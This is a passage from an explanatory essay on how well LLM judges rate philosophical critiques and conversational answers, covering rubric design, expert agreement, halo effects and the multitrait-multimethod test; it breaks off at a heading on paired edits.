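| Strength | How far the critique refutes those claims |
| Correctness | How much of what the critique says is true |
| Clarity | How precisely a careful reader can pin down what the critique means |
| Dead weight | How much of the critique neither argues, clarifies nor informs |
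| Single issue | Whether the critique sticks to one point |
| Overall | How good the critique is, all things considered |

A centrality of $p$ means that refuting the claims under attack would cut a believer's confidence in the position by a fraction $p$. Suppose a position gives two independent reasons for a conclusion, each 50% likely to be true and each sufficient alone. The conclusion is then 75% likely to be true. Refuting one reason lowers that to 50%, a loss of one third, so the centrality is about 0.33. Strength works the same way for the claims under attack.

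Clarity is different from ease of reading. A dense but rigorous proof gets a 1 for clarity, because a reader who makes the effort can tell exactly what it means. The logician's note on the copy question would also get a 1, since ease of reading counts only towards conversational competence.

Several rules for scoring strength exclude material that only sounds like argument. "Most philosophers think dualism is false" gets no credit as an objection to dualism, because it gives no reason to think so. "The position does not justify its claims" also gets no credit, because a critic could write it about almost anything. A critique gets little credit for a point that is "priced in", meaning that anyone who held the position would already know it. If someone recommends a policy because of one advantage, "it could have downsides" is priced in unless the critic names one. But raters must not mark an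 objection down just because they have heard it before.

### Why centrality and strength go together

It is often unclear which claim a critique attacks. Suppose someone thinks a copy of you would be you because it would have all your memories, and a critic replies, "The copy would be standing somewhere else, and where you are is essential to who you are." One rater could take the target to be the claim that the copy shares everything essential to you. That claim is central, but the reply barely damages it, so the rater might give 1 for centrality and 0.1 for strength. Another rater could take the target to be the claim that the copy is in the same place as you. The reply refutes that claim completely, but the argument hardly depends on it, so this rater might give 0.1 for centrality and 1 for strength.

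The raters seem to disagree by 0.9 on both scales, yet they agree that the reply is weak. Multiplying the two scores gives 0.1 in each case. Cooper and colleagues therefore compare only the product, which measures how far the critique refutes the position as a whole. They kept the separate scores because they helped raters think about a critique and understand each other's scoring.

To get the overall score, the rater starts with the product and adjusts it for insight, clarity, errors and irrelevant material. Good writing can help raise a middling critique from 0.5 to 0.6. That makes sense for a score of overall quality, but the score then partly reflects style, so the product alone is a better model for scoring conceptual contribution.

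### Measuring a judge's mistakes

Cooper and colleagues compare a model's ratings with an expert's using a weighted loss that ranges from 0 for identical ratings to 1 for the largest possible difference. In the formula, each $d$ is the absolute difference between the expert's rating and the model's, and $d_{\text{product}}$ is the absolute difference between their values of centrality multiplied by strength.

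$$L = 0.5\,d_{\text{overall}} + 0.2\,d_{\text{product}} + 0.1\,(d_{\text{clarity}} + d_{\text{correctness}}) + 0.05\,(d_{\text{dead weight}} + d_{\text{single issue}})$$

If the expert scores a critique below 0.5 for clarity, only the clarity and overall scores count, and each gets half the weight. This is because experts can't reliably judge the strength of a critique they don't understand.

Here is the loss for Claude Opus 4 on the critique that puts the "ought" in the wrong premise.

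| Score | Emery Cooper | Claude Opus 4 | Weight | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Centrality × strength | 1 × 0 = 0 | 1 × 0.9 = 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.18 |
| Correctness | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Clarity | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Dead weight | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Single issue | 1 | 1 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Total | | | | 0.73 |

This was one of the model's largest mistakes, with an average loss of 0.242. By the same formula, the other two experts were only 0.02 and 0.045 away from Emery Cooper on this critique.

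In its written reasoning, Claude noticed that the first premise only describes a belief. It then mistakenly decided that a belief about what someone ought to do brings in an "ought" anyway, and called the critique insightful for making this point.

Cooper and colleagues consider this a typical failure, in which the model reaches a wrong verdict without much thought. Adding worked examples to the prompt made models reason more thoroughly and avoid some of these mistakes. Turning on a model's built-in "thinking" mode sometimes helped and sometimes hurt, usually by a small amount. The models tested were from 2025 or earlier.

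The choice of formula also affects how good the judges look. If the measure is the average squared error on the overall score, only a few of the best models beat a dummy judge that gives every critique the dataset's average, a little over 0.3. This judge makes few large errors because most critiques score low, but it doesn't separate good critiques from bad ones.

### How far the experts agreed

Four people rated the same 52 critiques, and two more rated 43 and 23 of them. They worked alone at first, then spent seven to eight hours in two meetings discussing their ratings. They were told to change a rating only for a reason about the critique itself, not just because the others disagreed.

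Each person's first ratings were 0.081 to 0.127 away from the group's final average, as measured by the loss formula. Their ratings after the discussion were 0.058 to 0.069 away. GPT-5, the best model in the paper, was 0.169 away.

The comparison somewhat favors the human raters, because their own ratings make up the final average and GPT-5 didn't take part in the discussion. A fairer test uses 209 critiques that both Emery Cooper and Caspar Oesterheld rated. Oesterheld's ratings were closer to Cooper's first ratings than GPT-5's were, but not by a huge margin (0.139 away, compared with 0.208).

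Some of the early disagreement came largely from rating mistakes rather than philosophical differences. Emery Cooper rechecked most of her ratings before she saw anyone else's, and this alone reduced the distance between her ratings and the final average from 0.123 to 0.077. Several large gaps in correctness ratings arose because someone had misjudged by eye how many of a critique's statements were true. Asking raters to check their own work could provide much of the benefit of a long meeting.

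The raters reduced most large disagreements to 0.3 or less. In one case, they largely agreed about the strength of a critique even though they disagreed about its conclusion. The approach predicts this, but one case isn't enough to confirm the prediction.

Three large disagreements remained. In one, the raters found each other's interpretations implausible. Another was about a critique of the claim that only other people's actions can make you unfree. The critic compared someone born without legs to someone whose government removed theirs at birth, and argued that it seems odd to call only the second unfree to walk. Three raters gave this critique between 0.70 and 0.78 overall, and Emery Cooper gave it 0.35. The raters differed about how convincing the comparison was, and a rubric can't resolve a difference in intuitions.

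The third disagreement among raters concerned a proposal that the state should move households to mix ethnic groups more evenly. A critic objected that people have a right to choose where they live. Scores for the objection ranged from 0.13 to 0.70, partly because raters disagreed about whether the proposal had already taken that right into account. More context would help, such as a sentence in which the proposer explains why the policy should override that right.

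The raters occasionally couldn't explain differences of less than 0.3 in the middle of the scale. One step on a scale from 1 to 5 corresponds to 0.25 on theirs, so marks finer than that might add little. Most of the raters had helped to build the dataset and may share habits of argument that other philosophers lack. Cooper and colleagues accept that different raters might have produced different results.

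### The Conceptual Reasoning Index

LMCA has since grown. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, describe a release with 1,461 arguments against 560 position texts and a total of 2,140 ratings. They use it for 60% of an index of how well models reason about conceptual questions. The other 40% comes equally from two other tests:

- ACCoRD checks whether a model's stated beliefs and preferences are consistent. A model that gives "A and B" a higher probability than "A", for example, has contradicted itself.
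- DTBench has 407 multiple-choice questions about decisions where someone has predicted your behaviour or you are dealing with near copies of yourself. Unlike the arguments in LMCA, Epoch AI explains, these questions have objectively correct answers.

On 10 August 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest score, 73.6 out of 100. Cooper and colleagues estimate that the best achievable score is about 91. They think a perfect judge would get about 85 on LMCA, because the experts' ratings contain noise, and 100 or very close to it on the other two tests. This gives a weighted average of $0.6 \times 85 + 0.2 \times 100 + 0.2 \times 100 = 91$. Scores had risen roughly linearly since late 2024, and the team expected models to start approaching the LMCA ceiling in about a year.

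The index only partly measures how well a model judges arguments. A model can hold a shallow view consistently, and the best models already score close to the maximum on DTBench, where Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of the questions correctly. Someone choosing a judge for conceptual contribution should therefore look at the LMCA score by itself.

The current LMCA score also differs from the loss in the paper. According to Epoch AI, which republishes the results, the score is the correlation between the model's overall ratings and the experts' average overall ratings, multiplied by 100. A correlation is not affected by whether a judge is harsh or generous. If the experts gave three arguments 0, 0.5 and 1, a judge that gave them 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 would have a perfect correlation. That judge could rank answers well, but its marks would make a terrible argument look almost as good as an excellent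 one.

The correlation also uses only the overall score, which includes some credit for good writing. A judge could still score higher by recognising the style of the team's own critiques. A high LMCA score is therefore good evidence that a judge agrees with the experts but weaker evidence that it follows the arguments. Reporting results separately for critiques by the team, other people and models would show how much the judge relies on recognising who wrote them.

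A model that can judge arguments may be unable to produce them. It might identify the problem that two copies pose once someone describes the case, but never come up with the case itself. The index currently measures only judging. To test whether a model can produce arguments, Cooper and colleagues ask it to write a new argument against a position text. A second model then rates the new argument, using the rubric and the existing arguments with their ratings. The team reports that the second model's ratings are fairly accurate, and hopes to add the test to the index.

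### What padding does to the scores

A good rubric should not give an argument extra credit for padding. Suppose someone claims that a copy of you would be you because it would have all your memories, and a critic replies with the case of two copies. The table shows how some extra sentences would affect the critique's scores under the LMCA rubric.

| Extra sentence | Effect |
|---|---|
| "Besides, we store our memories in the heart, which the machine can't copy." | Correctness falls, but centrality × strength stays the same. |
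| "Identity is a continuity of becoming." | Dead weight rises. |
| "Most philosophers would reject your view." | Strength doesn't rise. The sentence is a bad argument, so it doesn't count as dead weight. |
| "In other words, you are one person and they are two." | None, because repeating a point for clarity is not dead weight. |

Adding a weak argument to a good one doesn't lower the product of centrality and strength. Suppose a position rests equally on two claims. A critique that refutes one and ignores the other has a centrality of 0.5 and a strength of 1. If the critic adds a failed attack on the other claim, the centrality rises to 1 and the strength falls to 0.5, so the product is still 0.5. Even a critique made up mostly of wrong arguments generally keeps the full product for its one correct argument, unless the additions change what that argument means.

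This rule is fair to the critic, since a bad argument doesn't make a good one any less sound. But a critic who doesn't know which objection works can list ten and get full credit for the one that does. If a developer rewarded a chatbot for the product alone, the chatbot would learn to write lists. The correctness score can be used to detect this when the other nine are wrong, so a developer should report that score alongside the product.

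Long-windedness is harder to catch, because the rubric doesn't count it as dead weight. An argument three times as long as it needs to be can keep its product, its correctness and its dead-weight score of zero, though the overall score may fall a little if the rater finds the critique tedious. This leniency is right for a score of contribution, because the reader still gets the whole argument. The excess length can be marked down under proportionate length.

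### A scale for conversational answers

An answer to the copy question usually has no position text to attack, so the LMCA rubric needs some changes. The judge can first note what the conversation already contains, including anything the person asking would obviously know, and then list the answer's steps. A step is either a claim with the reasons the answer gives for it, or a distinction with whatever shows that the two things can differ. A passage doesn't go on the list if the judge can't say in a plain sentence what it claims or distinguishes.

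The judge then gives each step three marks, for relevance, support, and addition. These correspond respectively to centrality, strength, and the rule about points already taken into account.

| Criterion | Low (1) | Middle (3) | High (5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The question would look the same if the claim were false | The claim affects one way of answering the question | An answer to the question stands or falls with the claim |
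| Support | The answer gives no reason, or the reason fails | The reason has some force but leaves an obvious reply open | The reason survives the best-known replies |
| Addition | Anyone who asked would know it already | The person may know it but hasn't connected it to the question | It gives the person a new argument, distinction or objection |

The mark for a step is the lowest of its three marks. An average would be misleading, because a claim that is central and true still contributes almost nothing if the person has just said it. Multiplying the marks would also work, but taking the lowest is simpler and shows what the step lacks.

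The answer gets the score of its best step. As in LMCA, weak additions can't lower that score, and a large number of mediocre steps can't raise it. The judge should also report how many separate steps score at least 3 and list any false claims.

Here are the main steps in the four copy answers.

| Step | Appears in | Relevance | Support | Addition | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| You can't be both copies, so continuing your psychology isn't enough to be you. | Deep answers | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
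| Whether the copy is you and whether your mental life goes on may be different questions. | Deep answers | 5 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| You would survive in the sense of memories and character, but not in the sense of your body. | Shallow answers | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Philosophers disagree, and there is no settled answer. | Shallow answers | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The deep answers get a 4 and have two steps that score at least 3. The shallow answers get a 2 and have no such steps. Plain and adorned versions get the same marks, because adornment adds no steps. The adorned shallow answer's closing thought about the journey might go on the list as "you may have to accept not knowing", but it would get a 1 for relevance, so the mark would stay at 2. The logician's note also gets a 4, though it has only one step.

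The argument about two copies doesn't get a 5 for relevance because it leaves open what happens when there is only one copy. A deep answer could address that with two more sentences: "Perhaps a copy is you only if there is just one. But then making a second copy would end your life, even though nothing happened to the first." These sentences state the best-known reply and give the person a reason to doubt it. They would bring the argument close to a 5, and they would also raise the answer's conversational score by helping it address the question directly.

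The marks depend on what the person has already said. Suppose they had written, "I know I couldn't be two people, but what if there's only one copy?" The argument about two copies would then get a 1 for addition, and the answer's mark would fall to 3, which the closing distinction would earn. The judge should base the marks on the conversation, not on a guess about the person's education. Otherwise two judges could disagree about the same answer because one imagined a philosophy student and the other imagined someone with no training in philosophy.

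This scale is a proposal, and nobody has yet tested how well judges agree when they use it. They would probably disagree most about addition, just as the LMCA raters disagreed about what was priced in. They might also divide an answer into different steps. Giving them all the same list of steps would fix that, but any mistake in the list would then affect every judge's marks.

### When form carries content

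A list of plain sentences can lose part of the original's meaning, and one missing word may be enough to change a claim. In an example from the LMCA rubric, the position is that perfect memory makes AI agents potentially very dangerous. A critic replies that remembering everything doesn't necessarily make an agent dangerous, and describes a harmless agent with perfect memory. The reply gets a very low score for centrality because the position was only that such agents could be dangerous. A judge working from a list that left out "potentially" would think the reply was devastating.

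Thought experiments are a harder case, because the reader's reaction is part of the evidence. "You would still be standing there, and the copy would be someone else" makes nearly the same claim as "The original and the copy would be two distinct people." But the first puts readers in the scene, where it is hard to believe that the person across the room is them. The second may not produce that reaction, which would leave readers with less reason to accept the claim.

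The judge can deal with this by using the list to decide what the answer claims and the original wording to decide how well it supports those claims. Vivid writing could then raise the mark again, so the judge should name the detail that makes the difference. In the first sentence, that detail is that you see the copy from the outside, as you would see anyone else. The judge can add it to the list, and a plainer sentence containing it should get the same mark. The morning coffee in the adorned deep answer would fail this test.

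Some people think a poem or story can convey an insight that no restatement captures. If they're right, this scale will undervalue such writing. A judge can quote the passage and explain what they think it shows, but shouldn't raise the mark for an insight that nobody can identify. Otherwise an empty sentence like "Identity is a continuity of becoming" could get credit on the same grounds.

### When format lowers the score

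The format of an answer can also hide its content. In *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?* (Kierans, Dutt and colleagues, 2026), twelve models tried to recover arguments from three encyclopedia articles on ethical theories. They received either an argument's premises or its conclusion and had to supply the other. An LLM judge compared their claims with a reference list.

The score, called F1, combines precision (the share of the model's claims that are on the reference list) with recall (the share of the list that the model found):

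$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

A model that offers four possible conclusions, one of them correct, has a precision of 0.25 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 0.4. A model that offers only the correct one has an F1 of 1.

All twelve models scored between 0.39 and 0.51. Kierans and colleagues then looked at one model's reasoning and found several ways it lost points without clearly misunderstanding the argument. It often listed too many conclusions. Sometimes it split a reference claim in two, for example by listing separately that deception is wrong and that breaking promises is wrong. The judge compared each half with the whole claim, matched neither, and gave a score of 0.

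In a second round with five newer models, the team changed the output format and the explanation of the task. Each model's score in its best condition was between 0.65 and 0.68. These scores overstate the effect, because the team chose the best condition for each model afterwards. When all five used the same improved instructions, their average rose from 0.51 to 0.58. Format alone doesn't explain even that gain, because the new instructions included the number of premises to look for, which is a hint about the answer.

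No format suited every model. Asking for only the most likely conclusion raised GPT-5.1 to 0.667 but left Gemini 3.1 Pro with 0.200. A ranking based on one format can therefore partly reflect which models suit that format.

The scores are also hard to interpret in absolute terms. The judge agreed only moderately with a human rater (a kappa of about 0.52), and no people took the test, so nobody knows what a good score would be. When the team removed the source passage and left only the premises, most scores barely fell and some rose. The researchers infer that the models already knew these arguments. If so, a model might score well by remembering an argument without being able to construct a new one.

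Two of these problems could affect the scale for conversational answers. First, if a judge put each sentence of the deep answers on a separate line, "two people are not one person" would look too obvious to add anything, and "continuing your psychology is not the same as being you" would look unsupported. A step must therefore keep a claim and its reasons together, even if the answer separates them. Second, a judge who only checked answers against a list of known arguments would give no credit for a good argument missing from the list.

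## Whether two rating scales give two separate scores

A judge asked to rate conversational competence and conceptual contribution will give two scores, but both may reflect a single opinion of the answer. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey of rubrics for language models, define a rubric's criteria as "mutually independent units". Writing two independent criteria is fairly easy, but the developer has to look at the judge's scores to find out whether they are independent too. The scales have discriminant validity if there is evidence that they measure different things.

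### The halo effect

Army officers rated qualities such as physique, intelligence, leadership and character, and the psychologist Thorndike (1920) found the correlations between their ratings "too high and too even". An early handbook, *Procedures in employment psychology*, gives his figures for one judge who rated 137 aviation cadets. The judge's ratings of intelligence correlated at 0.51 with physique, 0.58 with leadership and 0.64 with character.

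These figures are too high because clever people aren't that much fitter than everyone else. The correlations of intelligence with physique and with leadership are also too similar, since intelligence surely has more to do with leadership. Thorndike concluded that the officers had a general opinion of each man and let it influence their ratings of his separate qualities, which is called the halo effect.

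A high correlation doesn't prove a halo effect, because the qualities may really be correlated. People who think clearly often explain things clearly, and a developer who improves a chatbot may improve both its manner and its arguments. Psychologists had recognised this by 1939, when Bingham published a paper called *Halo, Invalid and Valid*.

The correct correlation also depends on which answers the judge reads. The four copy answers scored 3.8, 4.2, 4.2 and 4.6 for conversation and 4, 4, 2 and 2 for contribution, which gives a correlation of -0.71. A judge whose scores for those answers had a correlation of 0.3 would be badly wrong, even though 0.3 is low. If half the answers came from an excellent chatbot and half from a terrible one, a perfect judge's scores might have a correlation of 0.9.

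### Five criteria on Arena-Hard Auto

Arena-Hard Auto is a benchmark of 500 difficult questions that people had asked chatbots. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) had four LLM judges compare various models' answers to these questions with a baseline model's. For each pair, the judge gave verdicts on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then an overall verdict. Each verdict had five levels, from one answer being much better to the other being much better.

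In one group of a dozen models, most pairs of criteria had a rank correlation above 0.93, averaged over the four judges. Feuer and colleagues conclude that the judges couldn't meaningfully tell the criteria apart.

That may be right, but some of the correlation has other explanations. The models ranged from OPT-125M, a tiny model from 2022, to GPT-4, so some were probably worse than others at nearly everything. The instructions also linked some of the criteria. The judges were told not to mix criteria, but also that short answers typically score higher on both correctness and conciseness.

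Feuer and colleagues then tested whether the overall verdicts followed from the criteria. They fitted the formula

$$o = \beta_0 + \beta_1 f_1 + \beta_2 f_2 + \beta_3 f_3 + \beta_4 f_4 + \beta_5 f_5 + \epsilon$$

where $o$ is the overall verdict, each $f$ is the verdict on one criterion, each $\beta$ after the first is the weight that fits the data best, and $\epsilon$ is whatever the criteria can't explain. They also tried a version with squares and products of the criteria, which did slightly better. The table shows how much of the variation in the overall verdicts remained unexplained.

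| Judge | Unexplained |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 44.6% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 51.9% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60.0% to 60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87.4% to 90.5% |

The criteria agreed closely with each other but poorly with the overall verdict. This seems odd, because if all five reflected one general impression, the overall verdict should have reflected it too. One possible explanation is that the rank correlations compare whole models, so random errors in single verdicts cancel out, while the formula predicts each verdict separately.

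Some of the unexplained variation comes from the formula rather than the judges. The instructions asked judges to weight the criteria differently for different tasks, so correctness might matter most for a medical question and style for a poem. The formula uses one set of weights for all questions, so it would fit badly even if a judge followed the instructions perfectly. The researchers also recorded replies with no readable verdict as ties. These made up less than 0.1% of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts but 8% to 40% of DeepSeek's, depending on the setting, which may explain part of the gap between the two models.

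### How Elo ratings hid the problem

Arena-Hard Auto uses the Bradley-Terry formula to turn the verdicts into Elo ratings, which summarise each model's wins and losses in one number. It counts a strong preference three times as much as a weak one. The ratings on the five criteria explained 99.8% of the variation in the overall ratings, so anyone who saw only the ratings would think the judges had followed the rubric almost perfectly.

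An extreme invented case shows how this can happen. Chatbots A and B answer the same 100 questions. The judge finds A more correct on the first 50 and B more correct on the other 50, but prefers the less correct answer overall every time. Each chatbot still wins 50 times on correctness and 50 times overall, so A and B get equal ratings on both scales. The ratings depend only on how many times each chatbot won, not on which questions.

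The 99.8% may also be high because each setting had only 10 to 12 models, and a formula with five weights can fit so few ratings quite well by chance.

### Halo in essay marks

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, tried to separate halo from real ability. Twelve LLM judges marked 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam on five competencies, and the main analyses were preregistered. The average correlation between a judge's marks on different competencies ranged from 0.48 to 0.79 across judges, but Sunkavalli doesn't treat this as evidence of halo, because good writers tend to be good at several things.

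Instead, he used a statistical model to predict each mark from the quality of the essay, the severity of the judge and the difficulty of the competency. The residual is the actual mark minus the prediction. If a judge who marks an essay higher than predicted for grammar also tends to mark it higher than predicted for argument, the residuals will correlate. The correlation averaged 0.264 and ranged from 0.15 for two versions of Claude Sonnet to 0.49 for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite.

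Whether this is more than trained people show depends on the calibration, the set of marks used to fit the statistical model. The planned comparison used people who had marked two sets of school essays in English. Their average was 0.148, which made the LLM judges seem worse, but the judges had marked different essays on different criteria. Sunkavalli therefore had LLM judges mark the English essays too, on the same criteria as the people, and fitted one model to all the marks.

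| English essays | People, calibrated alone | People, calibrated with LLM judges | LLM judges, calibrated with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.00 to 0.07 | 0.36 and 0.47 | 0.07 to 0.36 |
| Set 8 | 0.26 | 0.53 and 0.59 | 0.27 to 0.58 |

The people now showed more halo than most of the LLM judges, probably because the model estimates each essay's quality from its marks. When the model has only two people's marks, it counts much of their shared impression as quality. When it also has marks from 11 LLM judges, the estimate mostly follows the LLM judges. A person who likes an essay more than the LLM judges do will then seem to give it high marks for everything, which looks like halo even if the person is right.

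Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved. He added the second comparison after seeing the first result, and warns against comparing halo figures from studies with different essays or calibrations. So we can't say whether a judge's halo figure of 0.264 is good or bad without more information.

### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed a test that relies on more than one correlation. It requires scores for at least two qualities from at least two methods. In this example, the qualities are conversational competence and conceptual contribution, and the methods are an LLM judge and a panel of experts. All the numbers below are invented, and those in brackets are reliabilities, which measure how consistent each score is with itself.

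| | LLM judge: conversation | LLM judge: concept | Experts: conversation | Experts: concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge: conversation | (0.92) | | | |
| LLM judge: concept | 0.85 | (0.90) | | |
| Experts: conversation | 0.60 | 0.50 | (0.80) | |
| Experts: concept | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.30 | (0.75) |

The LLM judge's concept score correlates at 0.40 with the experts' concept score. On its own, this suggests modest convergent validity, which is the agreement expected between different methods of measuring the same quality.

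But the LLM judge's concept score correlates more strongly with the experts' conversation score (0.50) than with their concept score. This is a failure because a score should agree best with other measures of the same quality. The judge's concept score is a better guide to which answers the experts thought were pleasant and clear than to which ones they thought had good arguments.

The other failure is that 0.40 is far below the 0.85 correlation between the LLM judge's two scores, which are supposed to measure different qualities and have little in common except the judge. The experts' two scores correlate at only 0.30 on the same answers, so a real link between conversing well and thinking well doesn't explain the 0.85.

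The LLM judge does better on conversation. Its conversation score correlates at 0.60 with the experts' conversation score, which is higher than both the 0.50 and the 0.35 but lower than the 0.85. Both of the judge's scores seem to reflect mainly how it rates the conversation.

Random error could in principle explain the low agreement on concepts, since noisy scores can't correlate strongly with anything. Dividing a correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities estimates what it would be without the noise. For the LLM judge's two scores, this gives

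$$\frac{0.85}{\sqrt{0.92 \times 0.90}} \approx 0.93$$

so the scores are almost interchangeable. The 0.40 becomes 0.49 and the 0.50 becomes 0.59, so the concept score still agrees better with the wrong expert score.

Reliabilities depend on the answers as well as the judge. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 check short science answers against lists of ten points. A standard reliability coefficient was 0.5223 for Claude's verdicts and 0.5231 for verdicts with no mistakes. In simulations with a fixed error rate, the coefficient ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending on how much the answers varied in quality. All the numbers in a matrix should therefore come from the same set of answers, including good and bad ones on both scales.

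The set should also be large. A standard test would need about 400 answers to find the gap between 0.40 and 0.50 statistically significant at the 5% level. With 100 answers, the gap could easily be due to chance. The gap between 0.40 and 0.85 would be clear with far fewer.

The experts' scores can show a halo effect too. Rao and Callison-Burch point out in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) that correctness correlates at 0.94 with overall helpfulness in HelpSteer2, a set of chatbot answers with human ratings. Correct answers are usually more helpful, but a judge could match those correctness ratings closely just by rating helpfulness. A developer can reduce the problem by asking some experts to rate only conversation and others to rate only contribution.

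### Ways to keep the scores apart

The two scores can move together for two reasons. A judge who has just given an answer 5 for conversation may be reluctant to give it 1 for contribution. The answer's charm may also influence each score directly, even if the judge giving that score has never seen the other scale.

Asking for each score in a separate call to the model prevents only the first. Sunkavalli tried this with six cheaper judges on 125 essays. The median residual halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, with decreases for five of the six judges. This exploratory test suggests that separate calls help a lot but don't fully solve the problem.

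Feuer and colleagues also tried separate calls for correctness, conciseness and style. The scores changed a great deal but the model rankings stayed largely the same, so the three rankings must still have been about as similar to each other as before. That could mean the answers themselves create the halo, or that the better models really were better on all three criteria.

Rao and Callison-Burch tested whether LLM judges are more accurate when they score each criterion in a separate call. Three judges scored nine sets of human-rated material, both with the whole rubric together and with a single criterion per call. Of the 27 comparisons, scoring the whole rubric together was significantly more accurate in two, and separate calls were significantly more accurate in another two. The methods were about equally accurate in 16, and the remaining seven were inconclusive.

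This doesn't contradict Sunkavalli, because accuracy and halo are different. Suppose two judges each mark 100 answers for conversation and for concepts, and each gives 20 wrong marks on each scale, all too high. One judge's errors fall on the same 20 answers on both scales, while the other's fall on unrelated answers. Both judges are 80% accurate, but only the first shows a halo.

Separate calls also add less cost than their number suggests. Rao and Callison-Burch's judges needed 4.9 times as many calls but cost only 1.2 to 1.8 times as much, so a developer with two scales can easily afford separate calls.

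Using a different judge for each scale separates the scores further, but if both judges are language models, an ornate style that misleads one may well mislead the other. Rao and Callison-Burch also tested Jev, a model that chooses among permitted answers without writing any text. On 84 of the ratings where Jev was most confident and wrong, the three LLM judges gave the same wrong answer 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors had been independent.

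People can divide the work more sensibly, with a philosopher rating contribution and someone like the person who asked rating conversation, but the two may not be equally strict. On a scale from 0 to 1000, the average marks of Sunkavalli's harshest and most lenient judges differed by 219 points on the same essays, even though all twelve judges agreed about equally well with human marks (correlations of 0.47 to 0.56). If a lenient judge rates conversation and a harsh one rates contribution, every answer will seem better at conversation than at contribution. Comparing answers on one scale at a time is safer, as is having both judges first mark some answers whose correct marks are known.

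If one judge gives both scores, the order might matter. A language model that writes both in one reply generates the second score with the first already in its context. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that scores can shift when a rubric lists its score levels in a different order. This finding is about the order of levels within a scale, so it doesn't show which scale should come first.

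A developer can test whether one mark affects the other by asking for the conversation mark first on a random half of the answers and the contribution mark first on the other half. If charming answers get higher contribution marks when conversation comes first, the first mark is probably affecting the second. To reduce any such effect, human raters can mark every answer for contribution, take a break, and then mark them all for conversation in a new order. By then they may have forgotten many of their first marks.

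Separate scales don't help a rater who can't judge the quality in question. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2025) had crowd workers, experts and language models compare answers with deliberate flaws. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. Wu and Aji therefore proposed Multi-Elo, which gives each quality its own Elo rating. It significantly improved the language models' evaluations, especially of factual accuracy, but not the crowd workers'.

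Perhaps the models could supply many of the relevant facts when asked, while the crowd workers didn't know or didn't check them. If so, asking laypeople to rate only contribution may not help when they can't follow the argument about two copies. If a judge's verdicts on arguments actually reflect charm, both rankings will measure charm, because calculating separate Elo ratings can't remove a halo effect from the verdicts.

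### Averages, minimums and pairs

Even when a judge keeps the two scores separate, a developer can lose the distinction by averaging them. The table shows how two rules treat the copy answers and the logician's note. One rule accepts an answer if its average is at least 3, and the other requires at least 3 on each score.

| Answer | Conversation | Contribution | Average | At least 3 on each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
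| Plain deep | 3.8 | 4 | 3.9 | Yes |
| Adorned deep | 4.2 | 4 | 4.1 | Yes |
| Plain shallow | 4.2 | 2 | 3.1 | No |
| Adorned shallow | 4.6 | 2 | 3.3 | No |
| Logician's note | 1 | 4 | 2.5 | No |

Both shallow answers pass under the average because each extra point for conversation offsets a missing point for contribution. Giving contribution three times the weight would lower the adorned shallow answer to 2.65, so it would fail. But three extra points for conversation could still offset one missing point for contribution. A chatbot trained on any such average could therefore earn reward just by becoming warmer.

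Setting a minimum for each score prevents this trade. A warm answer still fails if it contributes too little, as does a good argument that the person can't read. But the rule treats all answers that meet both minimums as equal, and it isn't right for every conversation. Someone who has just lost a friend and asks whether the dead live on may need comfort more than an argument.

Minimums also make scoring errors matter more. Suppose an answer deserves 3.5 on both scales and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5. The answer will score below 3 on a given scale about 16% of the time, and on at least one scale about 29% of the time if the errors are independent.

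A harsh judge is a bigger problem. When Sunkavalli applied a pass mark of 600 out of 1000, 56% of all essays passed on the human marks but failed on one judge's marks. Adjusting that judge's marks using 100 human-marked essays reduced this to 10%, but another 16% of all essays then failed on the human marks and passed on the judge's.

Reporting both scores avoids choosing too early how to combine them. For this person, the adorned deep answer is better than the plain deep one because it scores the same on contribution and higher on conversation. Neither the plain deep answer nor the adorned shallow one scores higher on both, so the choice between them depends on what the chatbot is for. A developer who has to pick one can still use the minimum or average of each answer's scores, and others can see what the developer gave up.

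A pair of scores is useful only if the judge has passed a test like the matrix. The invented LLM judge above might give one answer 4.5 and 4.3 and another 2.2 and 2.1, and a reader would take the second number in each pair as a score for the arguments. Reporting one score and calling it a general impression would be more honest.

Each answer's two scores should also be kept together, because a chatbot's averages on the two scales don't show which answers scored well on both. Suppose one chatbot gets 3 for conversation and 3 for contribution on every answer. Another gets 5 for conversation and 1 for contribution on half its answers, and the reverse on the other half. Both average 3 on each scale, but if an answer needs at least 3 on both, all of the first chatbot's answers pass and none of the second's do.

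## Testing a judge by changing style and substance separately

A correlation between two scores can suggest that charm raises a judge's marks for contribution, but confirming this takes an experiment that removes the charm and checks whether the marks change. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) shows how a correlation can mislead. The researchers used two versions of the Gemma model as judges and found that length and style best predicted which texts the two scored differently. They then edited 24 texts with unusual gaps between the judges' scores, once to shorten them by almost a third and once to remove hedging and emphasis. Neither edit noticeably changed the gap, so length and rhetoric probably didn't cause it.

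### Paired edits

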